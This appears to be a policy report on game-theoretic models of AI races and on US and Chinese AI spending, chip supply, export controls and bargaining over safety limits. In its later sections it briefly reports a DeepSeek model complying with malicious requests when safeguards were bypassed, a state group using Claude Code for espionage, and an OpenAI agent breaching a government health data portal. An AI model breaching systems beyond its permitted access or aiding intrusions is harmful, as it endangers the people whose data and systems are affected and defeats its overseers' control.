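Xp is the compute used for performance, and Xs is the compute used for safety. A and B measure how productive the competitor is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve as it adds compute. The last exponent, θ, sets the strength of the trade-off between performance and safety. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. If θ is negative, better performance improves safety, which might be true of self-driving cars, since few people would buy an unsafe one.

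A competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a competitor with a performance of 3 against a rival's 1 wins 75 percent of the time. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). It pays for compute at a set price, gains 1 if it wins and nobody causes a disaster, and suffers a loss if anybody causes one.

When the competitors are identical, a higher compute price makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a competitor doubles all its compute without changing how it divides it. Its s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, s rises by 19 percent, because the extra compute helps safety work more than it makes the safety problem harder. If θ is 2, s falls by 29 percent. A competitor that started with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster would have an 83 percent chance in the first case and a 74 percent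 chance in the second. When θ is above α/β, anything that makes all competitors buy less compute, such as a higher price, therefore makes the race safer.

A leader that buys enough chips to raise the price for everyone could therefore make the race either safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. There is little evidence on which side of the threshold AI falls. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That is mildly encouraging, but harmlessness in a chatbot is very different from the kind of safety that would prevent a catastrophe.

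A modest compute subsidy for only one competitor lowers safety if θ is not too low. As the subsidy becomes overwhelming, safety rises towards certainty, because the other competitor can no longer pose a serious threat and the subsidised one can use its cheap compute for precautions.

The next table applies the equations to an invented case in which θ is 2, α and β are 0.5, A is 2, B is 1, and each side loses 0.2 if either causes a disaster.

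| Leader's compute price | Follower's compute price | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.52 | 1 | 55% | 20.8% |
| 0.26 | 1 | 60% | 21.2% |
| 0.045 | 1 | 70% | 20.5% |
| 0.0037 | 1 | 80% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 55% | 19.0% |

Buying the leader a modest advantage raises the risk slightly here. The larger problem is how big the subsidy must be to do any good. The leader's price must fall to about a twentieth of the follower's just to bring the risk back near where it started, and to less than a two-hundredth to bring it down to 17.5 percent. These figures would change with other values, but a government that doubles its companies' resources should not assume that this is enough to reduce the risk.

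In the last row, the leader has the same 55 percent chance of winning as in the second row, but its lead comes from denial, which makes the follower's compute cost more. The chance of disaster falls because denial takes compute out of a race in which extra compute is dangerous, whereas a subsidy adds more. This result depends on a high θ and assumes that the follower keeps buying at the higher price instead of building its own chip industry.

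The leader may also be better at turning compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues find that when θ is high, subsidising the more productive competitor is safer than subsidising the less productive one, because helping the less productive one narrows the gap between them and increases the pressure to cut corners. But at the highest values of θ, they find it safest to subsidise neither.

Another common argument, that a careful developer should get the most resources, holds in the model if its competitors think safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. It often fails if being careful means worrying more about a disaster. When the careful side is subsidised, the reckless side sacrifices safety to keep up, and the careful side may not be able to offset the added risk. Subsidising the reckless side can be safer, since it takes fewer risks once it is ahead, and the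 careful side will sacrifice less safety to catch up than the reckless side would.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also assume that a faster or more capable system has no extra value to a developer that has already won. If developers value performance for reasons other than winning, as companies with paying customers do, even an overwhelming subsidy might not make safety certain.

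### Followers that gamble

A follower can also respond to a growing gap by using technology before it is ready. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn to build a powerful and dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait. The most capable version it can build is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely and be sure of success, so a state that expects to get there first has a reason to wait.

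A simplified example shows why a follower might not wait. Suppose the follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 15 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. It values a win at 0, a loss at −e, where e is its enmity, and a disaster at −1. At an enmity of 0.8, waiting is worth −0.80 and deploying about −0.70, so it deploys. At an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth −0.30 and deploying about −0.33, so it waits.

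The follower gambles only when enmity is high and its technology has a reasonable chance of working. Under those conditions, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie, because a follower that catches up can achieve the same performance with technology it understands better, and so becomes more cautious. When enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, the follower holds back and a tie is more dangerous. A follower's willingness to gamble can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

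This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, in which a larger lead always made the winner safer. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader is certain to win, while in the later model a follower with older technology still has a chance. That follower loses interest only when its technology has almost no hope of working. A leader that slowly outspends a capable and hostile rival could therefore make the race more dangerous before making it safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders could sometimes help by bringing the follower level or moving the leader further ahead, although they think reducing enmity may work better.

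*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests this reaction in a two-player game. In each round, a player who plays safe moves 1 step and loses 1 point, while a player who plays unsafe moves 1.5 steps. The prize is 4 points in each round and 100 for winning the race. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the players do not know which round will be the last. A player who is two steps behind a safe rival needs four unsafe rounds to draw level. The main finding is that falling behind drives players to play unsafe. This fits the idea of the frustrated follower, but points in a game are a weak guide to how a government would treat the risk of a real catastrophe.

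Leaders can also invest in making the technology safer, but Stafford and colleagues find that this can backfire. In one of their examples, with low enmity, neither state uses its most capable version if each attempt carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If safety research lowers that risk to 16 percent, both states use it at every stage of the race, and the overall danger rises. The research has to lower the risk much further to make the race safer than it was before the research. A leader that offers its rival partial safety advances as an inducement might therefore encourage the rival to deploy sooner.

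Their model leaves out the cost of research and fixes the speed of progress. They do consider that a state might deploy a dangerous technology simply to end the race if competing became too expensive. They expect this to be rare, because a state under that much strain would normally invest in other weapons or sources of advantage. They also found it hard to identify any historical case in which research spending alone became unsustainable.

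That is a serious objection to the idea of exhausting a rival through AI investment. AI could be an exception because so much of its cost is in chips, power stations and buildings, so it is more like building a fleet than running a laboratory. But in that case, a strained follower might end the race by gambling instead of negotiating.

### Technology in return for leaving the race

In the models so far, the leader cannot offer the follower anything. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another working paper, models a leader that can offer the follower technology in exchange for no longer competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper contains the main formal argument for inducement in an AI race.

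Two states decide in each period whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a useful discovery, and any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause a failure that hurts both states. Both benefit from the knowledge they share, but the leader gets the whole benefit of anything that only it knows.

Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between the two states never changes. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the agreement ends and they race. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the follower gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. There are also fewer failures, because only one state is experimenting.

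In one worked example, an agreement is possible only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather race because the follower is too small a threat to justify an agreement. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when everyday AI advances are moderately valuable and the final breakthrough matters a great deal. If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4 in this example, no gap allows an agreement, because the leader has less to fear from racing.

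If everyday advances are worth little, a follower far enough behind stops whether or not the leader shares anything. If they are worth too much, neither state's promise holds and no gap is large enough to prevent a race. AI that earns a lot of money is closer to the second case.

Because of the Goldilocks effect, a leader that is one discovery ahead could help create a deal by pulling one further ahead, but it can then destroy the deal by continuing to invest, because it no longer wants to pay. The earlier bargaining condition did not depend on the size of the lead, because it assumed that the two sides could divide the prize in any proportion and enforce the division. In this model, each side keeps its promise only while the other can still punish it.

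The same reasoning explains why sharing technology can work when cash does not. If the leader pays the follower in cash, the gap keeps growing until the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can then stop paying. A follower that expects this will not agree to the deal. A single payment at the start also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. Cash can still work in other cases, such as when discoveries come slowly.

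The agreement can sometimes hold without full verification. It survives, though only for some parameter values, in a version of the model where the follower can do research in secret and in another where the leader can hide its discoveries. A cheating follower has to pay for research it would otherwise get free, and a failure would expose it. Stafford and Trager still think that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

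Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the countries that objected could have built a bomb within about ten years, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate. They insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the final treaty promised it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

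Critics of this reading point out that the United States had no firm plan to reward members when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared nuclear technology with some non-members. Some research also finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb, which is a worry for anyone who would share AI in the same way. The promise of technology seems to have been necessary to get the treaty through, but it is much harder to say how far that promise explains why so few countries have built the bomb, since nuclear-armed allies also protected some of those that didn't.

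The nuclear bargain also differs from what supporters of AI safety limits usually want. In the model, the follower gives up the most powerful technology, while the leader has less reason to hurry but accepts no restriction on developing it. A leader that handles the breakthrough badly could still cause a disaster, and the follower would have no right to stop it.

### Models in which players invest or sign

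Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled research races as contests in which firms choose how much to invest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) builds on that work and adds a risk of disaster that research creates for everyone. It also separates what a company has built from what it has released. In the model, internal capabilities become visible, earn profits and create risk only after a delay. If real races work like this, a leader's investment may put little pressure on the follower until products appear, and until then the follower may be competing against a position the leader has already passed.

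*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) focuses on when to deploy. In its model, the chance of a safe result rises with the time τ that a player spends learning and equals 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 a year, ten years of learning give a 63 percent chance of safety, and doubling the rate would give the same chance in five years. But the rate is fixed and identical for both players, and the paper leaves the choice of how much to invest in safety research to companion work. That choice matters because a rich leader could spend its money on learning faster instead of on a bigger lead.

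*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge that competitors can sign, under which the winner gives a fixed share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the safety level is 0.25. If the winner must give away half the prize, and the competitors regard those donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.44 and the safety level rises to 0.45.

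Bova and colleagues find that companies have most to gain from the profit-sharing pledge when the race is most dangerous. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to fear being the only one to give something up. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company that had just won control of a transformative technology might be powerful enough to ignore it. The pledge also doesn't restrict anyone's training runs, although it can make them safer.

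| Model | Where capability comes from | Can a competitor stop racing? | Can competitors make an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Chance | No | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Chance | No, but it can compete less | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute that they buy | No | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | Learning at a fixed speed and no cost | It can wait to deploy | No |
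| Stafford and Trager | Research, either on or off, at a fixed cost | Yes | Yes, technology in return for exit |
| Bova and colleagues | Chance | No | Yes, sharing of profits |

None of these six models includes a leader who chooses how much to spend in order to get a rival to accept a limit on both of them, and none allows the competitors to renegotiate as costs and positions change. The models are therefore much better evidence about how investment affects safety than about whether it can produce a treaty.

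They do show a problem with the bargaining condition, which treated the danger of the race as fixed. In the 2013 model, at an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. For a prize worth 100, the expected loss from a disaster falls from 60 to 20. If verification would cost the two sides 30 together, the danger alone was enough to make an agreement worthwhile before the leader pulled further ahead. Afterwards, an agreement would be worthwhile only if they were also spending at least 10 on the race. The leader's investment would have made the race safer but weakened the case for an agreement, while a 20 percent chance of disaster remained.

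## Does American AI spending put China under economic strain?

American companies are investing about six times as much in AI data centres as Chinese companies in 2026. China's AI spending burdens its economy far less than the arms race burdened the Soviet Union's. But a few Chinese companies pay for most of it, and the largest now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, as do most of their American rivals.

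### What each side spends

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, largely on chips and data centres. In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

Estimates of China's AI spending depend on which companies they include. Goldman Sachs, cited in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, expects Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to spend about $100 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* adds state telecoms companies, AI developers and data-centre operators, and reaches 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), double the 2025 figure. The highest total, $220 billion, comes from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank. According to The Korea Times'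 *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), that total includes $60 billion for training and running models.

Goldman Sachs warns that these sums understate what China gets for its money, because data centres cost much less to build there. But estimates of Chinese capacity are unreliable. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published figures differed by a factor of 15, so they mapped more than 1,000 facilities themselves.

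Computing power is the best measure of AI capacity. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up. Epoch AI has also compared Nvidia's output with that of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer.

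| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 17% | Rhodium Group |
| All AI-related spending, 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | 26% | The Korea Times |
| Data-centre power, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | 43% | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Share of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 14% | Epoch AI |
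| Chips from the leading designer, 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 4% | Epoch AI |

China does much better on electricity than on computing power, partly because its chips are weaker and partly because data centres also do ordinary work such as running websites. Electricity does not hold it back. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sides layer by layer and puts China ahead in energy, while the United States and its allies dominate chips and cloud computing.

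### A small share of a large economy

American output is roughly $32 trillion a year and Chinese output roughly $21 trillion. On those round figures, data-centre investment is about 2.5 percent of American output and 0.7 percent of Chinese output. Even the $220 billion total is about 1 percent of Chinese output. By comparison, the Soviet Union spent 14 to 16 percent of its output on defence, according to the CIA's main series.

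The comparison is slightly unfair, since the Soviet figure covers a whole military and China has to pay for its armed forces as well as its AI. But matching all $800 billion of American data-centre investment would still cost China less than 4 percent of its output. China's economy is also larger relative to America's than the Soviet Union's was. China has to spend about 1.5 percent of its output to match each 1 percent of American output, while the Soviet Union had to spend at least 1.75 percent.

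The Chinese government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Goldman Sachs. This is a modest sum, about 0.3 percent of output a year, but increasing it might be harder than its size suggests. Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that the country's banks and public finances are increasingly inefficient at supporting growth, and that policymakers are not dealing with the problem.

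So far, the American build-up has not discouraged China from investing. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. The ratio is closer to six in 2026. Rhodium expects Chinese investment to grow to $193 billion in 2027. Bank of America forecasts $1,163 billion for the big American cloud companies that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The two forecasts cover different sets of companies, but together they put Chinese investment at about a sixth of the American level, roughly the same as in 2026.

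### How many chips China can make

In May 2026, McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies that year. The claim matters because he wants to use China's dependence on American chips as leverage.

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is nearly twice as high, at just under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published earlier by McGuire's own institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, put the share at 4 percent in 2026 and projected that it would not fall to 2 percent until 2027, on assumptions generous to Huawei.

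These figures cover only Huawei and Nvidia, while McGuire's covers all Chinese and American production. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Huawei to supply just over half of the 2.1 million advanced AI chips that Chinese companies ship in 2026. If the other Chinese chips add as much computing power as Huawei's, China's total would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 8 percent of Nvidia's output, but Google, Amazon and others also design chips, so the share of all American production must be lower. McGuire's figure would be right only if American companies produced about 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's output. His figure is probably too low, but China very likely makes less than a tenth as much as the United States.

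DIGITIMES also gives Chinese suppliers 13 percent of the world market by number of chips. That overstates their share of computing power, because Huawei's newest chip has less than a sixth of the peak performance of Nvidia's B300.

Memory is the immediate bottleneck. AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and China makes very little of it. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease after that, but by then Nvidia's chips will be even further ahead in performance.

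China has access to more computing power than its own chipmakers supply. Its companies buy some Nvidia chips legally, rent others in foreign data centres, and obtain more through smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, though the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

American export policy affects the balance of computing power more than any plausible change in American spending. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reproduces 2026 projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if it allowed sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China.

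### Where the strain shows

The best evidence of economic strain is in company accounts. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which is the cash left after paying for operations and investments, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion and Tencent's was minus 69 billion, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Some of the shortfall arose because Tencent paid for a lot of computing power in advance. Its free cash flow would otherwise have been positive, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*.

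Chinese AI developers have less capital to draw on. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. In early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised over ten times as much in one quarter as all Chinese AI start-ups, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The share prices of two leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have since fallen to about a tenth of their peak.

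Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks money will probably matter more than chips in the long run. If he is right, outspending China is more likely to work than the small share of output suggests, because the companies doing the research would run short of money long before the country did.

It is harder to show that American spending causes the shortage. Rhodium blames part of it on weak consumer spending in China, which reduces the shopping and advertising profits that pay for AI. The remark by DeepSeek's founder is better evidence that American spending contributes, because American companies largely determine how big the largest models are. If they had built smaller ones, DeepSeek could have kept up with less money.

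Export controls affect Chinese finances in two opposite ways. They make each unit of computing power more expensive. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much raw performance from Nvidia as from Huawei, assuming prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip. But the controls also limit how much Chinese companies can spend. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it could not get enough chips. In 2026 domestic supply increased and Nvidia chips became easier to buy, so Chinese investment doubled and the cash ran out. Denying chips to a country that is behind can therefore protect it from the financial strain that outspending it is meant to cause.

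The United States tightened its controls in November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to provide Chinese customers with substantial computing power. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted the company's next model would take longer to train. He also predicted that the rules would speed up the development of China's chip industry. Running existing models is less of a problem, because it often depends more on memory speed than on raw performance, and Huawei's chip may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar.

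Neither company has left the race. Tencent plans to keep investment near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Tencent may also move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Rhodium expects government money to go mainly to chips rather than to the companies that train the most advanced models. Such spending would make China less dependent on American suppliers but would not relieve DeepSeek's shortage of money.

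### What AI earns

Customer revenue offsets part of the cost of an AI race, but much less for China than for the United States. Rhodium estimates that all Chinese AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 percent of what the companies it surveyed are investing. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly ten times as much, which is about 13 percent of American data-centre investment.

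Both percentages make the business look worse than it is, because a data centre built this year will serve customers for several years and the cloud companies also earn money by renting out computing power. Alibaba's revenue from AI and cloud services rose 53 percent in a year, to 61 billion yuan in the third quarter. Still, the Chinese companies recover a smaller share of their investment than the American ones, so even with AI revenue, the follower is under more strain than the leader.

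China has little reason to believe that American companies building AI for profit would stop for an agreement, so their spending is a weak bargaining chip.

### Catching up cheaply

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give its reported training cost as under $6 million and say that the news cut Nvidia's market value by $589 billion in a day. A note at the end of their article says that an AI model largely wrote that part. DeepSeek's own accounts show that the training figure covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, and excluded staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases.

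R1 was therefore much more expensive than investors first thought. Astral Codex Ten adds that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2, another Chinese model, provides strong evidence that Chinese developers use computing power more efficiently than Americans. It is more likely that their costs were low because others had already done much of the work. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, a technique known as distillation. McGuire describes a wider Chinese campaign that combines distillation with chip smuggling.

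Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary. McGuire put the lag at eight months in May 2026. Goujon and colleagues rated the two countries' models as equal in August, and Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier, citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Even if McGuire's more cautious estimate is right, China has stayed within a year of the United States with about a seventh of the computing power, which is hard to explain unless advances spread cheaply.

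The same eight months could also be a significant lead. McGuire says that AI capabilities double every four months, which would make the best American systems about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. He thinks the United States could extend its lead to 18 or 24 months, which at the same rate would make its systems about 23 or 64 times as capable. But he would extend the lead by closing loopholes in the export controls. More American investment would also produce more advances for Chinese developers to copy, unless American companies get better at protecting them.

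Open models also let the follower put financial pressure on the leader. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a study for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese developers publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. When customers switch to cheap Chinese models, American companies lose revenue they were counting on to pay for their data centres. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China intends this. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers five possible explanations for the free releases. The simplest is that the models cost much less to train than American ones, so developers lose little by giving them away.

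### Staying dangerous on a smaller budget

Russia has kept rough nuclear parity with the United States on a far smaller budget. A country trailing in AI may have an even easier task, because most military and intelligence work doesn't require the best model.

Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China would accept a lag of one or two years while it built up its own chip industry, which might take ten years. Meanwhile, it would use its models in drones, robots and missile targeting faster than the United States. The account rests mostly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government has decided. If the account is accurate, American spending on ever larger models puts pressure on China in an area where it has chosen not to compete.

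A follower can also use the leader's own systems. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 targets, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 percent of the work. About four of the intrusions succeeded. The group did not need a Chinese model, so the operation did not depend on China matching what Anthropic spent to train Claude.

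### How exposed the United States is

American companies' finances have deteriorated about as quickly as those of their Chinese rivals. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They raised $163 billion in net debt over those six months, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. In their most recent quarter, they spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered this spending from its operations.

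Bank of America expects the big cloud companies to fall about $163 billion short in 2027. Stopping their AI spending would also be expensive. Moody's, cited in Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms’ AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), counts about $1.2 trillion in data-centre leases signed by six American companies, including more than $820 billion for leases that have not begun.

Seven large American technology companies still made $141.6 billion in profit in the third quarter, a fifth more than a year before. Their customers include other large American companies, and when PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at such companies, none planned to cut their AI budgets. The technology companies can borrow for a long time if those customers keep buying and investors remain patient.

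Investors have already become less patient. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies in general to invest more. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days of its stock market debut.

Some announced spending has also been late. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. In the same AI-drafted part of their July 2026 article, Dodge and Hochberg wrote that actual investment lagged well behind the announcement. Such delays weaken a spending commitment, though they matter less when the cloud companies are already building so much with their own money.

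The American economy also depends on the AI boom. The China Finance 40 Forum team expects AI investment to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth in 2026, but less than 0.4 points to Chinese growth. A sudden stop in that investment would therefore hurt the United States more than China. An American president who agreed to halt data-centre construction might cause a recession, whereas Soviet leaders could hope that ending the arms race would free resources for the rest of their economy.

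### Which side could keep going longer

If China tried to match American AI spending, it would probably have to stop before the United States did. American companies have far more revenue than Chinese ones, and Moody's finds that they can raise money on much better terms. Epoch AI estimates that China is also 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

China is not trying to match American AI spending, and could probably sustain its present level of investment for many years. If private investors withdrew, the government could use state banks and state-backed funds, which China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists among the main sources of AI finance. Beijing has supported new industries this way before. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares the surge of investment in AI with the state capital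 that built China's solar panel and electric car industries.

The American build-out depends on private investors, who could lose confidence within a few months. If they did, the United States might slow down first, without winning any safety limits in return. A crash might also hurt China. Rhodium thinks continued Chinese expansion depends on the stock market too, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43 percent between late July and late November.

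Any forecast of which side would give way first is very uncertain because it depends on future AI revenue, how strictly the United States enforces its export controls, and how much the Chinese government would pay to keep its developers in the race. The shortage of Chinese-made memory is likely to be worst between now and 2028, so China will find it hardest to keep up then, but American companies will also be borrowing most heavily in those years.

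## Pressure, exchange or refusal in bargaining with China

Export controls affect the balance of computing power between the United States and China more than American spending does, so arguments about bargaining with China are mostly about the controls. Some strategists want to tighten them until China accepts safety limits. Others would offer China something in return for limits, possibly chips. A third group would keep the controls and refuse to negotiate limits.

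### Tightening the controls first

McGuire handled AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, after working on Russian arms control at the State Department. He argues that China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, although such an attack would harm both countries.

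McGuire considers three policies. The United States could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came nine months before Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests. Or it could close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips or make their own with American tools. He prefers the third policy and thinks it could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

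At that distance, he expects China to see American AI as a serious security threat and to want an agreement that constrains it even modestly. He also expects China to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating and help punish it. Talks could begin in the meantime, but only about safety, never export controls. The pressure in this plan comes from denial, so it does not depend on American companies spending more.

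Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a lead would help even without an agreement, because close competition puts pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. It also presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. However, Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain from tighter controls on them.

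Two earlier versions of the argument date from 2024. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and deny rivals the same inputs, until those rivals were better off giving up the competition and sharing in the benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules against spreading the technology.

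Both plans resemble Stafford and Trager's model, in which the follower leaves the race in return for technology and the leader stays free to build whatever it likes.

### Why a leader that far ahead would sign

McGuire explains why China might want limits after falling two years behind, but he says little about why the United States would still accept any. By his own account, China would have little leverage. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops wanting a deal once the follower is too far behind to threaten it. Anthropic expects a large lead to give democracies time to set the rules for AI, but it doesn't describe a cap or pause that American developers would accept.

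A long lead also makes a treaty less necessary for a leading country that wants to be cautious. If the United States is 24 months ahead and China's progress does not speed up, American developers could stop for a year to work on safety and still be 12 months ahead. With an eight-month lead, the same pause would leave them four months behind. The United States therefore needs China's agreement most when the American lead is small, but McGuire thinks China will not agree then.

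A Chinese model that trails American ones can still be dangerous, because Chinese developers often publish open-weight models and users can remove their safeguards. McGuire thinks both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities. A ban on such releases would affect American companies relatively little, since the leading ones mostly keep their best models private, and the United States might well sign one even if it were far ahead. The ban would be a safety limit, but it would leave both countries free to build more capable systems.

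American leaders could also want limits because their own AI systems frighten them. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026, and a longer lead over China does not by itself prevent such failures. Domestic opposition could also push leaders towards limits. Congress's reluctance to pay for missile defences helped push Richard Nixon's Pentagon towards a strict treaty, and in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. These motives would exist whatever the size of the American lead, so they are no reason to widen it before seeking limits.

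McGuire's plan also depends on verifying an agreement with China, though he writes that any such agreement would be impossible to verify today. He relies on better American models to change that but does not explain what they would be used to detect.

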